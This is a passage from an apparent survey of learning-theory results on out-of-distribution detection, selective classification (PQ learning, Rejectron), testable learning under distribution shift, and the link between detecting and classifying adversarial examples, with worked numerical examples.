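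A more general lemma covers any domain in which P and Q overlap, however slightly. If the class can achieve an ID risk of 0 and an OOD risk of 0 separately, the linear condition fails, because each possible answer in the shared region is sometimes wrong. Suppose the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.99. Some detector then has error rates that add up to 0.01, so its risk is at most 0.01 at every π. Detection for this pair is still unlearnable by the definition, even though that detector's risk is always within 0.01 of the best possible.

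### Impossibility with disjoint supports

Disjoint supports for P and Q are not enough to prevent these failures, as the box monitor shows. Suppose P produces the activations (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4) equally often, and Q always produces (0.6, 0.9). The supports are disjoint, but any box that accepts both ID points also accepts the OOD point. A box can therefore have an ID risk of 0 or an OOD risk of 0, but not both. At π = 0.5, the best risk is 0.25, from a box around just one ID point. When π is below one third, a box around both ID points is better. The linear condition fails again, this time because the detector can only use boxes.

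Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable under risk over all pairs with disjoint supports if the class of detectors meets three conditions:

- for every input, some detector in the class flags it;
- the class has a finite VC dimension *d*, counting only whether each detector answers "ID" or "OOD";
- there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

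Boxes meet all three, as do neural networks of a fixed size on a continuous input space.

The proof first extends the linear condition to several OOD distributions at once. For distributions over finitely many inputs, the extended condition requires one detector to be best for P and all the OOD distributions together. The proof then shows that this requirement conflicts with a finite VC dimension.

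Choose a detector that accepts *m* inputs, where *m* is at least *d* + 2, and split those inputs into a non-empty group I and a group O. Let P be uniform over I, and let Q always produce the same input from O. The chosen detector has an ID risk of 0, and by the first condition, some detector has an OOD risk of 0. A successful learner must therefore drive both risks towards 0. The learner cannot tell from its training data which input in O will appear, so it must eventually find one detector that accepts everything in I and flags everything in O.

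The same reasoning applies to every split in which I is not empty, so the class must be able to label the *m* inputs in every way except perhaps flagging all of them. It can therefore label any *m* − 1 of them in every way, since the remaining input can serve as I when the others are all OOD. Its VC dimension is at least *m* − 1, which is greater than *d*, a contradiction.

Boxes in two dimensions have VC dimension 4. Because this is finite, a learner given labelled examples from the test mixture could approach the best box for any P, Q and π, including those in the example above. A finite VC dimension gives no such guarantee when the learner has no OOD examples, even if the supports do not overlap.

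Boxes do succeed in a narrower domain space, where for every pair some box contains all the ID inputs and none of the OOD inputs. The tightest box around the training data lies inside that box, so it excludes every OOD input. By the formula from the first section, about 350 training examples keep its false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% probability. The impossibility theorem relies on pairs that no box can separate.

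### Impossibility for rankings

The AUC doesn't depend on the unknown share π, so the one-input example doesn't rule out learning under this measure. Every score has an AUC of 0.5 there, so every learner matches the best. Fang and colleagues show that the difficulty under AUC comes from not knowing which OOD distribution will appear, rather than from not knowing π.

Suppose P produces two inputs, *a* and *b*, each half the time. If Q always produces *a*, a score that ranks *b* above *a* has an AUC of 0.75, because it ranks the ID input higher when that input is *b* and ties when it is *a*. If Q always produces *b*, the opposite ranking has an AUC of 0.75. The learner sees the same training data in both cases, and any score's AUC averages 0.5 across them, so in at least one case the learner's AUC is at least 0.25 below the best possible.

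This example violates the AUC version of the linear condition, which requires the best AUC for a blend of two OOD distributions to equal the weighted average of the best AUCs for each. An even blend of the two distributions here is P itself, so its best AUC is 0.5, while the average of the two separate best AUCs is 0.75. The resulting theorem rules out learnability under AUC over all distributions whenever the class contains two scoring functions that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Like the corresponding theorem for risk, it holds regardless of the class's capacity.

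The theorem for disjoint supports assumes that, for each input, the class contains a scoring function that ranks it below all others. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the class of comparisons, meaning the yes-or-no rules for whether one input scores higher than another. If *d* is finite and the number of possible inputs is at least

(28*d* + 14) log(14*d* + 7),

OOD detection is not learnable under AUC. For *d* = 10, this is about 1,470 inputs if the logarithm is natural.

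To see why capacity matters, suppose there are *M* inputs, P is uniform over some group of them, and Q always produces one input outside the group. Some scoring function ranks that input last, so the best AUC is 1. The learner isn't told which outside input Q produces, so it needs a function that ranks the whole ID group above all the other inputs. The class must contain such a function for each of the 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 2 ways to divide the inputs into two non-empty groups. A single ranking works for at most *M* − 1 divisions, so exponentially many rankings are needed, but with a finite *d* the number of rankings grows only as a power of *M*. If the learner had examples of both ID and OOD inputs, a finite *d* would be enough for it to approach the best AUC in the class.

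### Finite input spaces and neural networks

Detection becomes learnable on disjoint supports if the number of possible inputs is finite and the hypothesis class is large enough. In this setting, with a single ID class, Fang and colleagues assume that each input is flagged by at least one detector in the hypothesis class and that one detector accepts everything. They prove that OOD detection is learnable under risk exactly when the hypothesis class contains every possible detector, except possibly the one that flags everything.

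The splitting argument explains why the class has to be so large. Such a class is also sufficient, because a learner can accept the inputs that occurred in training and flag all others. This learner never misses an OOD input, since the supports are disjoint, and it raises a false alarm only when an ID input did not occur in training. With *M* possible inputs and *n* training examples, the expected false-alarm rate is at most *M*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. A black-and-white image with nine pixels has 512 possible values, so about 3,800 examples bring this rate below 5%.

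When there are several ID classes, a learner can combine such a detector with an ordinary classifier. Fang and colleagues prove that this works if the loss for confusing two ID classes is never greater than the loss for mistaking an ID input for an OOD one. Under AUC, the corresponding requirement is that, for every pair in the domain space, some function in the class of scoring functions ranks all ID inputs above all OOD inputs.

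These results lead to a theorem about fully connected neural networks, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. Some network size makes OOD detection learnable on disjoint supports if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem applies when the input space is infinite. When it is finite, any large enough network can reproduce every possible detector, which makes detection learnable.

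The theorem also covers detectors that threshold a score computed from a network's outputs, such as its highest class probability. Fang and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for those methods. The theorem shows that the form of the score does not prevent success if the learner can choose any weights. However, engineers often train a network only to classify ID inputs and compute the score afterwards, and the theorem does not show that this training produces suitable weights.

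### What "finite" means for digital images

Digital images automatically meet the finiteness condition. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the digit benchmark, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>1888</sup>, possible images. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the number is about 10<sup>7398</sup>.

A network would need more than 10<sup>1886</sup> weights to reproduce every detector on the digit format, if each weight is a 32-bit number. With *W* such weights, it can encode at most 2<sup>32*W*</sup> different detectors. There are 2<sup>*M*</sup> detectors on *M* inputs, so the network needs at least *M*/32 weights.

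The impossibility theorems apply to networks of realistic size even though the input space is finite. For a class of comparisons with a VC dimension of one trillion, the AUC theorem applies once there are about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible inputs. There are more possible greyscale images with just seven pixels than that.

A limited number of training examples is just as large an obstacle, whatever the class. Suppose P is uniform over a randomly chosen half of *M* possible inputs, and Q is uniform over the other half. After *n* examples, the learner can identify the inputs in its sample as ID, but it has no information that distinguishes one unseen input from another. Averaged over all choices of the halves, its false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1 − 2*n*/*M*, while a detector given the two halves would make no errors. To bring this sum down to 0.1, the learner needs at least 0.45*M*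 examples; the digit benchmark has 60,000.

In this hard case, making one pixel slightly brighter turns a familiar image into an unfamiliar one about half the time. Collections of photographs do not behave like this. The positive theorem for finite spaces and its matching lower bound both allow every possible division of the pixel arrays into familiar and unfamiliar ones, so the theorem is of little practical use for images, and the lower bound does not show that detection fails on photographs. A useful guarantee has to exclude most of these divisions.

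### The compatibility condition

One way to narrow the domain space is to allow only finitely many ID distributions. Fang and colleagues justify this by noting that researchers build detectors from a finite number of datasets. They prove that, with this restriction and a bounded input space, OOD detection is learnable under risk if and only if a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution and every ε above zero, a single detector comes within ε of both the best ID risk and the best OOD risk for all the OOD distributions paired with that ID distribution.

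For example, suppose a working sensor always reads 0 and a faulty one reads either −1 or 1. Each detector in the class accepts either all readings above some limit or all readings below some limit. A detector that accepts readings above −0.5 flags the fault at −1, and one that accepts readings below 0.5 flags the fault at 1, so the linear condition holds for each fault separately. But no detector in the class accepts 0 and flags both faults, so compatibility fails. The training data contain only zeros, so the learner cannot use them to determine which fault the detector must flag. Adding a detector that accepts only readings between −0.5 and 0.5 solves the problem.

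When compatibility holds, the learner can use its data to identify which ID distribution on the list the data came from, then return the detector prepared for that distribution. Fang and colleagues show that the excess risk can fall almost as fast as 1/√*n*. This result assumes that the true distribution is on the list and that someone has found a compatible detector for it. The first assumption can fail in practice. For example, a car maker may have five datasets, but the roads its customers drive on may not exactly match any of them.

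Another positive theorem covers what Fang and colleagues call density-based spaces. It allows infinitely many ID distributions but restricts where inputs can occur. An equal mixture of P and Q must have a density between 1/*b* and *b* throughout a region of finite volume, for some fixed number *b*. The class must also have finite capacity and contain an error-free detector for each pair. Inputs that are not ID then belong to Q, and Q cannot be concentrated in a tiny part of the region.

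With one ID class, a learner can choose the detector that accepts all the training inputs and the smallest volume of other inputs. If its false-alarm rate is ε, its miss rate is at most *b*<sup>2</sup>ε. For *b* = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate is at most 4%. The assumption is reasonable if OOD inputs are spread widely, but it excludes an adversary who always sends the same unfamiliar input.

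### Whether to expect a universal algorithm

Fang and colleagues conclude from these results that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and that different scenarios need different algorithms. The theorem about all distributions is weak evidence for this on its own, because its hard case has identical ID and OOD distributions and penalises the learner for not knowing π. The example with randomly chosen halves is better evidence, because its ID and OOD supports are disjoint and a perfect detector exists, yet every learner with too few examples has error rates that add up to nearly 1.

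However, a single algorithm can work across many scenarios if they share some structure. Fang and colleagues consider domain spaces in which every OOD input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every possible ID input. They point out that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds there if the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. For one ID class, the detector can accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flag it otherwise. This detector never misses an OOD input, and it needs no information about Q except τ.

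Dividing the space into cells no more than τ across gives a bound on the false alarms. An ID input can cause a false alarm only if no training example fell in its cell, so the earlier formula applies with *M* as the number of cells. For two activations between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, 225 cells are enough to cover the space, and about 1,660 examples bring the expected false-alarm rate below 5%. For 40 activations and τ = 1, a grid with seven divisions per neuron has about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> cells. Only cells that ID inputs can reach count towards the bound, so the detector may need far fewer examples if the activations occupy a small part of the space.

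The advice to design a separate algorithm for each scenario does not always work either, because in some scenarios no algorithm succeeds under the definition. The fog example has only one P and one Q, but detection is still unlearnable under risk when π can vary.

Fang and colleagues treat handwritten digits and photographs of textures as a case with a gap between the supports, because the two differ in content and style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different classes, are much more alike, and their distributions may overlap. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible in such cases.

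## Assumptions and extra data that make detection learnable

A designer can avoid the negative results of Fang and colleagues by assuming more about the distributions or giving the learner more data. Garov and Chaudhuri study the effect of assumptions. Their learner still receives only ID examples, but it is also given the share π of OOD inputs, and its detector may accept any set of inputs rather than being limited to a restricted class. In the non-uniform version, the learner also chooses when to stop drawing examples. It must eventually stop, and its risk must then be within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

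Knowing π makes no difference to learnability when an error-free detector exists in every case. For example, if π is 0.1 and the learner can reduce the risk to 0.005, the miss rate, which has a weight of 0.1 in the risk, is at most 5%, and the false-alarm rate is below 0.6%. These rates don't depend on π, so the detector's risk is at most 0.05 for any other π. The impossibility results below therefore hold even if the learner knows π.

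### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Suppose P is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1 except for a tiny gap, and Q always produces the same point *y* inside the gap. The supports are disjoint, and a detector that accepts everything except *y* makes no errors.

Suppose a learner stops after 1,000 examples when there is no gap. A gap one billionth wide has about a one-in-a-million chance of affecting the training sample, so the learner's detector almost never depends on where the gap is. If the detector accepts a fraction *v* of the interval, a gap at a random position falls in the accepted part with probability *v*. The average miss rate is then *v* and the false-alarm rate is about 1 − *v*, so they add up to about 1, the same as for random guessing.

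Drawing more ID examples does not help, because no finite number of them can rule out a narrower gap. Using a similar construction, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every learner has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) in some case, which is 0.25 when half the test inputs are OOD. The earlier impossibility theorem for disjoint supports relied on a class of detectors with limited capacity, but here every detector is available.

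The same example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension and the linear condition holds in every case. Each detector in the example's class accepts the whole interval except for one point. None of them can flag two points of the interval, so the VC dimension is 1. The class contains an error-free detector for each case, so the linear condition holds, yet no learner can find that detector. This is consistent with the positive theorem about the compatibility condition, because that theorem allows only finitely many ID distributions and the gap here can be in infinitely many places.

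### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

When the assumptions are stronger, a learner can use what Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every pair of distributions in the domain space whose ID support contains all the training examples. It accepts the inputs that lie outside the OOD support of every such pair and flags the rest. The true pair is always one of these pairs, so the detector never misses an OOD input. Accepting any other input would risk a miss under at least one pair that fits the data.

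For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, every OOD input lies more than 1 away from every possible ID input, and the training examples are 0, 0.7 and 3. No OOD input can lie within 1 of any of these examples, so the procedure accepts the points from −1 to 1.7 and from 2 to 4. It flags 1.8, which is 1.1 from the nearest example. The assumption allows P to produce only the three training points and Q to produce only 1.8.

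With the same three examples, different assumptions give different detectors:

| Assumption | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| Supports may overlap | none |
| Supports are disjoint | 0, 0.7 and 3 only |
| Supports are more than 1 apart | −1 to 1.7 and 2 to 4 |
| Supports are disjoint and the ID support is convex | 0 to 3 |
| ID support is convex and the supports are more than 1 apart | −1 to 4 |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Assuming the ID region is convex justifies accepting 1.8, which lies between two ID examples, but not −0.5, which lies outside their range.

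Under the separation assumption, the procedure is the nearest-neighbour detector from the previous section, with a distance threshold derived from an assumption about Q. This rules out misses, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the amount of training data. In common practice, engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts a fixed share of ID inputs, such as 95%, which controls false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses.

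The box monitor is also a case of the procedure, under the assumption that the possible ID activations fill a box and that OOD activations fall outside it. In the earlier example with two neurons, this assumption justifies accepting the empty corner at (0.6, 0.9) and flagging (0.7, 0.5). If the designer instead assumes that the ID and OOD supports are more than 0.2 apart, the procedure flags the corner, which is 0.32 from the nearest training point, and accepts (0.7, 0.5), which is 0.14 from one.

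Overestimating the distance can do more harm than underestimating it. If the designer assumes 0.3 when the true distance is 1.1, the detector still misses nothing, but it needs more examples to avoid false alarms. If the designer assumes 2, the detector accepts everything from −2 to 5 and misses every OOD input at 1.8. The ID examples are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use them to tell which assumption is correct.

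### Separation, smoothness and convexity

Separation alone does not give a uniform guarantee. Suppose 300 points lie on a line, spaced 2 apart, with P uniform over 200 of them and Q uniform over the other 100. After 100 training examples, at least 100 ID points have not appeared, and the training data does not distinguish them from the OOD points. A detector that accepts the unseen points misses every OOD input, and one that flags them has a false-alarm rate of at least 50%. The same problem arises with more training examples if the row of points is longer.

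Garov and Chaudhuri turn this argument into a no-free-lunch theorem. They say that a domain space shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some pair has one part in its ID support and the other in its OOD support. The VC dimension of the domain space is the size of the largest set it shatters. Suppose this dimension is infinite and the domain space places no restriction on how P and Q distribute probability within their supports. Then, for any fixed number of examples, every learner has an expected risk of at least

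min{π, (1 − π)/2}

in some case. For π up to one third, this bound equals π, the risk of a detector that never raises an alarm. The converse fails, since the example with the narrow gap has a domain space of VC dimension 1.

A non-uniform learner avoids the problem by adding training examples until its measured false-alarm rate is low enough. Under the separation assumption, its detector never misses an OOD input, so the learner only has to reduce false alarms, which it can measure on fresh ID inputs. It makes the test stricter each time to keep the total chance of passing by luck small. The learner could not measure its miss rate this way because it has no OOD inputs. If the designer also knows a maximum width for the ID support, a single sample size works for every case.

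Assuming smooth densities can replace assuming a gap between the supports. A density is Hölder-continuous if, for fixed constants *C* and γ, its values at any two points *x* and *y* differ by at most *C*|*x* − *y*|<sup>γ</sup>. When γ is 1, *C* limits how steep the density can be. Suppose ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the density of Q has a steepness of at most 1. The learner can divide the interval into ten cells of width 0.1 and accept the cells that contain a training example.

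Because the supports are disjoint, Q has density zero at every ID point. Its density can rise to at most 0.1 within the cell containing that point, so the cell holds at most 0.5% of Q's probability. The ten cells hold at most 5%, so the miss rate is at most 5%. By the formula for cells in the previous section, about 74 training examples keep the expected false-alarm rate below 5%. If the steepness can be as high as 10, the learner needs 100 cells and about 740 examples.

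When P has the smooth density, few ID inputs can fall near a point that Q can produce. The learner then accepts a cell only if it contains clearly more training examples than could come from the low-density edge of P.

Convexity helps less. The learner can accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. On a line, one sample size is enough for all cases. In the plane, P might put 99% of its probability evenly on the edge of a disc and the rest inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags at least 99% of ID inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other learner solves the problem either. If P must have a density, it cannot place probability on the edge, and the hull covers nearly all of P as the sample grows. But P can still concentrate in a ring so thin that the learner needs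 more examples than any limit set in advance.

| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | yes | only with a limit on the width of the ID support |
| Hölder-continuous density for P or for Q | yes | only with a limit on the width of the ID support |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | no | no |
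| Convex ID support and a density for P | yes | no |

Each answer in the table covers all cases that satisfy the assumption, but detection may be easier in a narrower domain space. Every positive answer depends on an assumption that ID data cannot confirm. The separation and the smoothness of Q concern inputs that the learner has never seen. Convexity and the smoothness of P concern only the ID distribution, but a finite sample cannot rule out a small hole or a sudden drop in its density.

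Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind, or because practitioners encounter average cases rather than worst cases. They leave both explanations to future work. They also propose giving the detector a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which it could use, for example, to estimate π.

### Classifying some test inputs and rejecting the rest

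*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used unlabelled test inputs for a different purpose. Its learner must classify inputs correctly but may reject those whose labels it cannot determine. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from T, the distribution of all test inputs, familiar or not. T can be any distribution. The main assumption is that the correct labelling rule is the same under P and T and belongs to a known class with VC dimension *d*.

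The learner needs both the option to reject inputs and access to the test inputs. If P always produces the same input, the training labels give little information about any other input, so a learner that had to label everything could be wrong on most of T. If the learner chose what to reject without seeing the test inputs, an adversary who found one input that it accepts and mislabels could repeat that input throughout the test set.

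A learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so the guarantee has to limit rejections as well. It cannot limit them on T, which may contain nothing but unfamiliar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require two rates to be small: the rate of errors on T and the rate at which the classifier rejects inputs from P. They call this PQ learning, after their letters for the training and test distributions. The rejection rate on T then satisfies

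rejection rate on T ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, T).

If 30% of test inputs are OOD and the rest come from P, the total variation distance between the test distribution and P is at most 0.3. A classifier that rejects 2% of inputs from P therefore rejects at most 32% of test inputs.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier *h* that fits all the training labels. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until no such classifier is left. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

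Suppose the correct rule labels some unknown interval of numbers positive and everything else negative. The training data are 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 10, all of them negative and each number occurring many times, so *h* labels everything negative. Of 1,000 test inputs, 300 lie between 4 and 5, 12 lie between 7 and 8, and the rest are whole numbers from 0 to 10. An interval between 4 and 5 could be positive without contradicting any training label, and *h* would then be wrong on up to 300 test inputs. With ε set to 2%, Rejectron rejects those 300 inputs but keeps the 12 between 7 and 8, which make up only 1.2% of the test set. The positive interval cannot include both groups, because it would then contain negative training inputs.

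The bound on errors holds because the search includes the correct rule, which agrees with *h* on all the training data. If *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm could not yet stop. Rejections on P are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training input, and at most 1/ε classifiers define the rejected region. A region of such limited complexity that contains no inputs from a large training sample probably has little mass under P.

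With *n* training inputs and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and the error rate on T is at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

Intervals have VC dimension 2. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 4.5% for rejections and 8.9% for errors.

A similar theorem covers an adversary who knows *h*, the training data and the algorithm, and who can replace any of the test inputs. The error rate on the altered test set is still small, and the algorithm rejects few of the inputs that the adversary did not change. The adversary can also add training examples, provided their labels are correct. The theorem does not cover training examples with false labels, which can plant a backdoor.

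Rejectron rejects inputs that the model may get wrong, which the first section distinguished from unfamiliar inputs, so these guarantees do not make it an OOD detector. It accepts an unfamiliar input if all the classifiers that fit the training data agree on its label, and it accepts small groups of disputed inputs, such as the 12 above. A second algorithm, URejectron, comes closer to OOD detection because it uses no labels. It looks for any two classifiers in the class that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs. This gives nearly the same guarantees for any correct rule in the class, but it requires a harder search and can reject inputs unnecessarily. In an experiment with a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters, the simplest version of URejectron rejected mostly capitals from a mixed test set.

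### The cost in data and computation

PQ learning needs more data than ordinary learning. When training and test distributions are the same, reaching an error rate of ε takes about *d*/ε labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require on the order of *d*/ε<sup>2</sup> labelled examples when the distributions can differ. At ε = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many. Against an adversary, the learner also needs on the order of *d*/ε<sup>2</sup> test inputs.

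The test inputs must be available together before the learner decides what to reject. A car's monitor cannot wait for the next 100,000 photographs, but a website that has to classify images immediately could run the algorithm each night to find decisions that need review. The correct rule must also belong to the assumed class. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, so a 1% error rate for the best classifier can lead to errors and rejections of around 10%.

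Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, even if none fits it perfectly. This task, learning with arbitrary label noise, is computationally hard for many classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker procedure, reliable learning, is enough. It only has to learn with noise on one side. A reliable learner must produce almost no false positives, and it must miss almost as few positives as the best classifier in the class that has no false positives.

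Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier on the labelled data and splits all inputs by whether the classifier labels them positive or negative. Within each part, it trains reliable learners to recognise test inputs that clearly differ from training inputs, and rejects the inputs they recognise. Because of the one-sided requirement, the algorithm should almost never reject training inputs.

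A small example shows why the division into two parts is necessary. Each classifier in the class draws a line through the centre of the plane and labels one side positive. The training inputs are two opposite points, *u* and −*u*, and the test inputs also include a second opposite pair, *v* and −*v*. The labels of *u* and −*u* do not determine those of *v* and −*v*, so the algorithm must reject the second pair and keep the first. But a line through the centre always separates opposite points, so no classifier in the class can select both *v* and −*v*. After the division, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate the two points in each part.

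Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner, so the two tasks are equivalent in difficulty. They give evidence that this difficulty lies between that of ordinary PAC learning and learning with arbitrary noise:

- A parity function reports whether an odd number of certain bits equal 1. Parities are PQ-learnable in polynomial time, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems depend on this being hard.
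- A conjunction is true when all of certain conditions hold. Conjunctions are easy to PAC-learn, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also solve a long-standing open problem, that of PAC-learning rules that combine several conjunctions with "or".

In all these models, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the VC dimension, so the obstacle for conjunctions is probably computational.

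### Testing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the entire test set instead of individual inputs. The learner again has labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. In the basic version, one rule from a known class labels both sets correctly. Two requirements must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

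- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The method needs no assumptions about the test distribution, but its efficient algorithms require a known and simple training distribution, such as a normal distribution. Completeness doesn't cover test distributions that differ harmlessly from the training distribution, so a learner may reject them.

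Suppose the correct rule is again a line through the centre of the plane, and the training inputs are normally distributed around the centre. If the training data determine the line's angle to within 1 degree either way, labels are uncertain only in two narrow wedges, which cover 4 of the 360 degrees and contain about 1.1% of the training distribution. The learner measures what fraction of the test set falls in the wedges. It rejects the set if the fraction is 30% and accepts it if the fraction is 1%, because its classifier can be wrong only inside the wedges. Test inputs a hundred times farther from the centre than any training input can pass if they avoid the wedges, because the assumption about the rule determines their labels. Most OOD detectors would flag such inputs.

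This method fails when the boundary is so far from the centre that all the training inputs have the same label, because the data then give no information about the boundary's direction. The learner instead predicts that label everywhere and checks that few test inputs lie far out in any direction. It checks this by comparing moments, which are averages of products of the inputs' coordinates. For example, the average fourth power of a standard normal variable is 3. If the test inputs have the same average along some direction, at most 3/5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.5%, of them can lie more than 5 from the centre in that direction.

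Klivans and colleagues extend moment matching to other classes, including decision trees and rules that combine several linear boundaries. Their learner fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels and classifies inputs by its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree 2*k*, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match between the training distribution and the test inputs, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the test inputs. The proof also requires one polynomial above the correct rule and one below it, both approximating it closely on the training distribution. A good fit then carries over to the test inputs even though the learner has no labels for them.

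Matching moments spares the learner from having to establish that the two distributions are the same, which can take a number of samples exponential in the number of coordinates, but it can still take a lot of computation. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. For boundaries through the centre, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of coordinates *d* and in 1/ε. For a single linear boundary in any position, the time is *d*<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup>, so the power of *d* grows as the permitted error ε shrinks.

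Some classes are much harder to learn with this guarantee than without it. Examples include monotone functions on *d* bits, whose output never switches from positive to negative when a bit is turned on, and convex regions in *d* dimensions. For a fixed error rate, ordinary PAC learners for these classes take time that grows roughly as 2<sup>√*d*</sup> on the training distributions considered. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner meeting the two requirements above needs time exponential in *d*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at *d* = 100 an ordinary learner takes about a thousand steps, while one meeting both requirements needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

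PQ learning is at least as demanding, because a PQ learner can also provide this kind of guarantee. It can reject the whole test set whenever its selective classifier rejects too many test inputs, which rarely happens if the training and test distributions are the same. If the learner accepts the set, the classifier can be wrong or undecided on only a few inputs.

Neither method can detect a change in the labels. Suppose a tenth of the road signs change meaning after training but look the same. The unlabelled photographs then have the same distribution as the training photographs, so completeness requires the learner to accept them, even though its labels are now wrong for a tenth of the signs. Klivans and colleagues measure this problem by λ, the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. They prove that no learner can guarantee a test error below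 the order of λ, and a learner cannot determine how large λ is from unlabelled inputs.

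## Detecting adversarial inputs compared with classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022; first posted in 2021) shows that a model gains only a limited advantage from being allowed to reject adversarial inputs instead of having to label them. If we ignore computing time, a detector that withstands changes of a given size is equivalent to a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Researchers have built many detectors on the assumption that rejecting an input is easier than labelling it. For example, if someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog, a defender who cannot recover the label "cat" might still notice the alteration.

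### Robust risk with and without rejection

Labelled inputs are drawn from a distribution, and an attacker may move each input by a distance of at most ε. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any pixel value, written ℓ<sub>∞</sub>. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to 8. Another common choice, ℓ<sub>2</sub>, is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers.

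A classifier's risk is the share of unaltered inputs it mislabels. Its robust risk at ε is the share of inputs for which it mislabels the original or some altered version within distance ε.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also output "reject". It succeeds on an input *x* with label *y* if it outputs *y* on *x* itself and either *y* or "reject" on every altered input within ε of *x*. Its robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which it fails. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk, with or without detection.

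Suppose every cat is represented by the number 0 and every dog by 10. A detector labels inputs below 2 "cat" and inputs above 8 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who moves a cat by up to 8 gets either "cat" or "reject", and the same holds for dogs. No classifier without the option to reject can be robust at 8, because an attacker can move either animal to 5, and the classifier must give 5 a single label.

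### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's main result, Theorem 4, starts from a detector with risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. It constructs a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search for an input *x′* within ε/2 of *x̂* that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for *x′*.
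3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

In the example, ε/2 is 4. The detector rejects 4, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The detector accepts only inputs below 2 in that range, so the classifier answers "cat". For 6, it searches from 2 to 10 and answers "dog". For 5, it could give either answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover 5 because it is more than 4 away from both animals.

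The bound on ordinary risk holds because the classifier copies the detector's label for every unaltered input that the detector accepts. For the robust risk, suppose the classifier mislabels some *x̂* within ε/2 of an unaltered input *x*. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector mislabels *x̂*, which is within ε of *x*.
- The detector mislabels the *x′* that the search found. By the triangle inequality, *x′* is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*.
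- The search found nothing. Since *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂*, the detector must reject *x*.

The detector fails on *x* in all three cases. The classifier therefore fails only on inputs where the detector also fails, so its robust risk is at most β.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares this construction to decoding an error-correcting code. In the three-bit repetition code, a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver detects the error. To correct it, the receiver chooses the nearest codeword. The receiver decodes 001 as 000, which is right if noise flipped one bit but wrong if the sender transmitted 111 and noise flipped two. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one.

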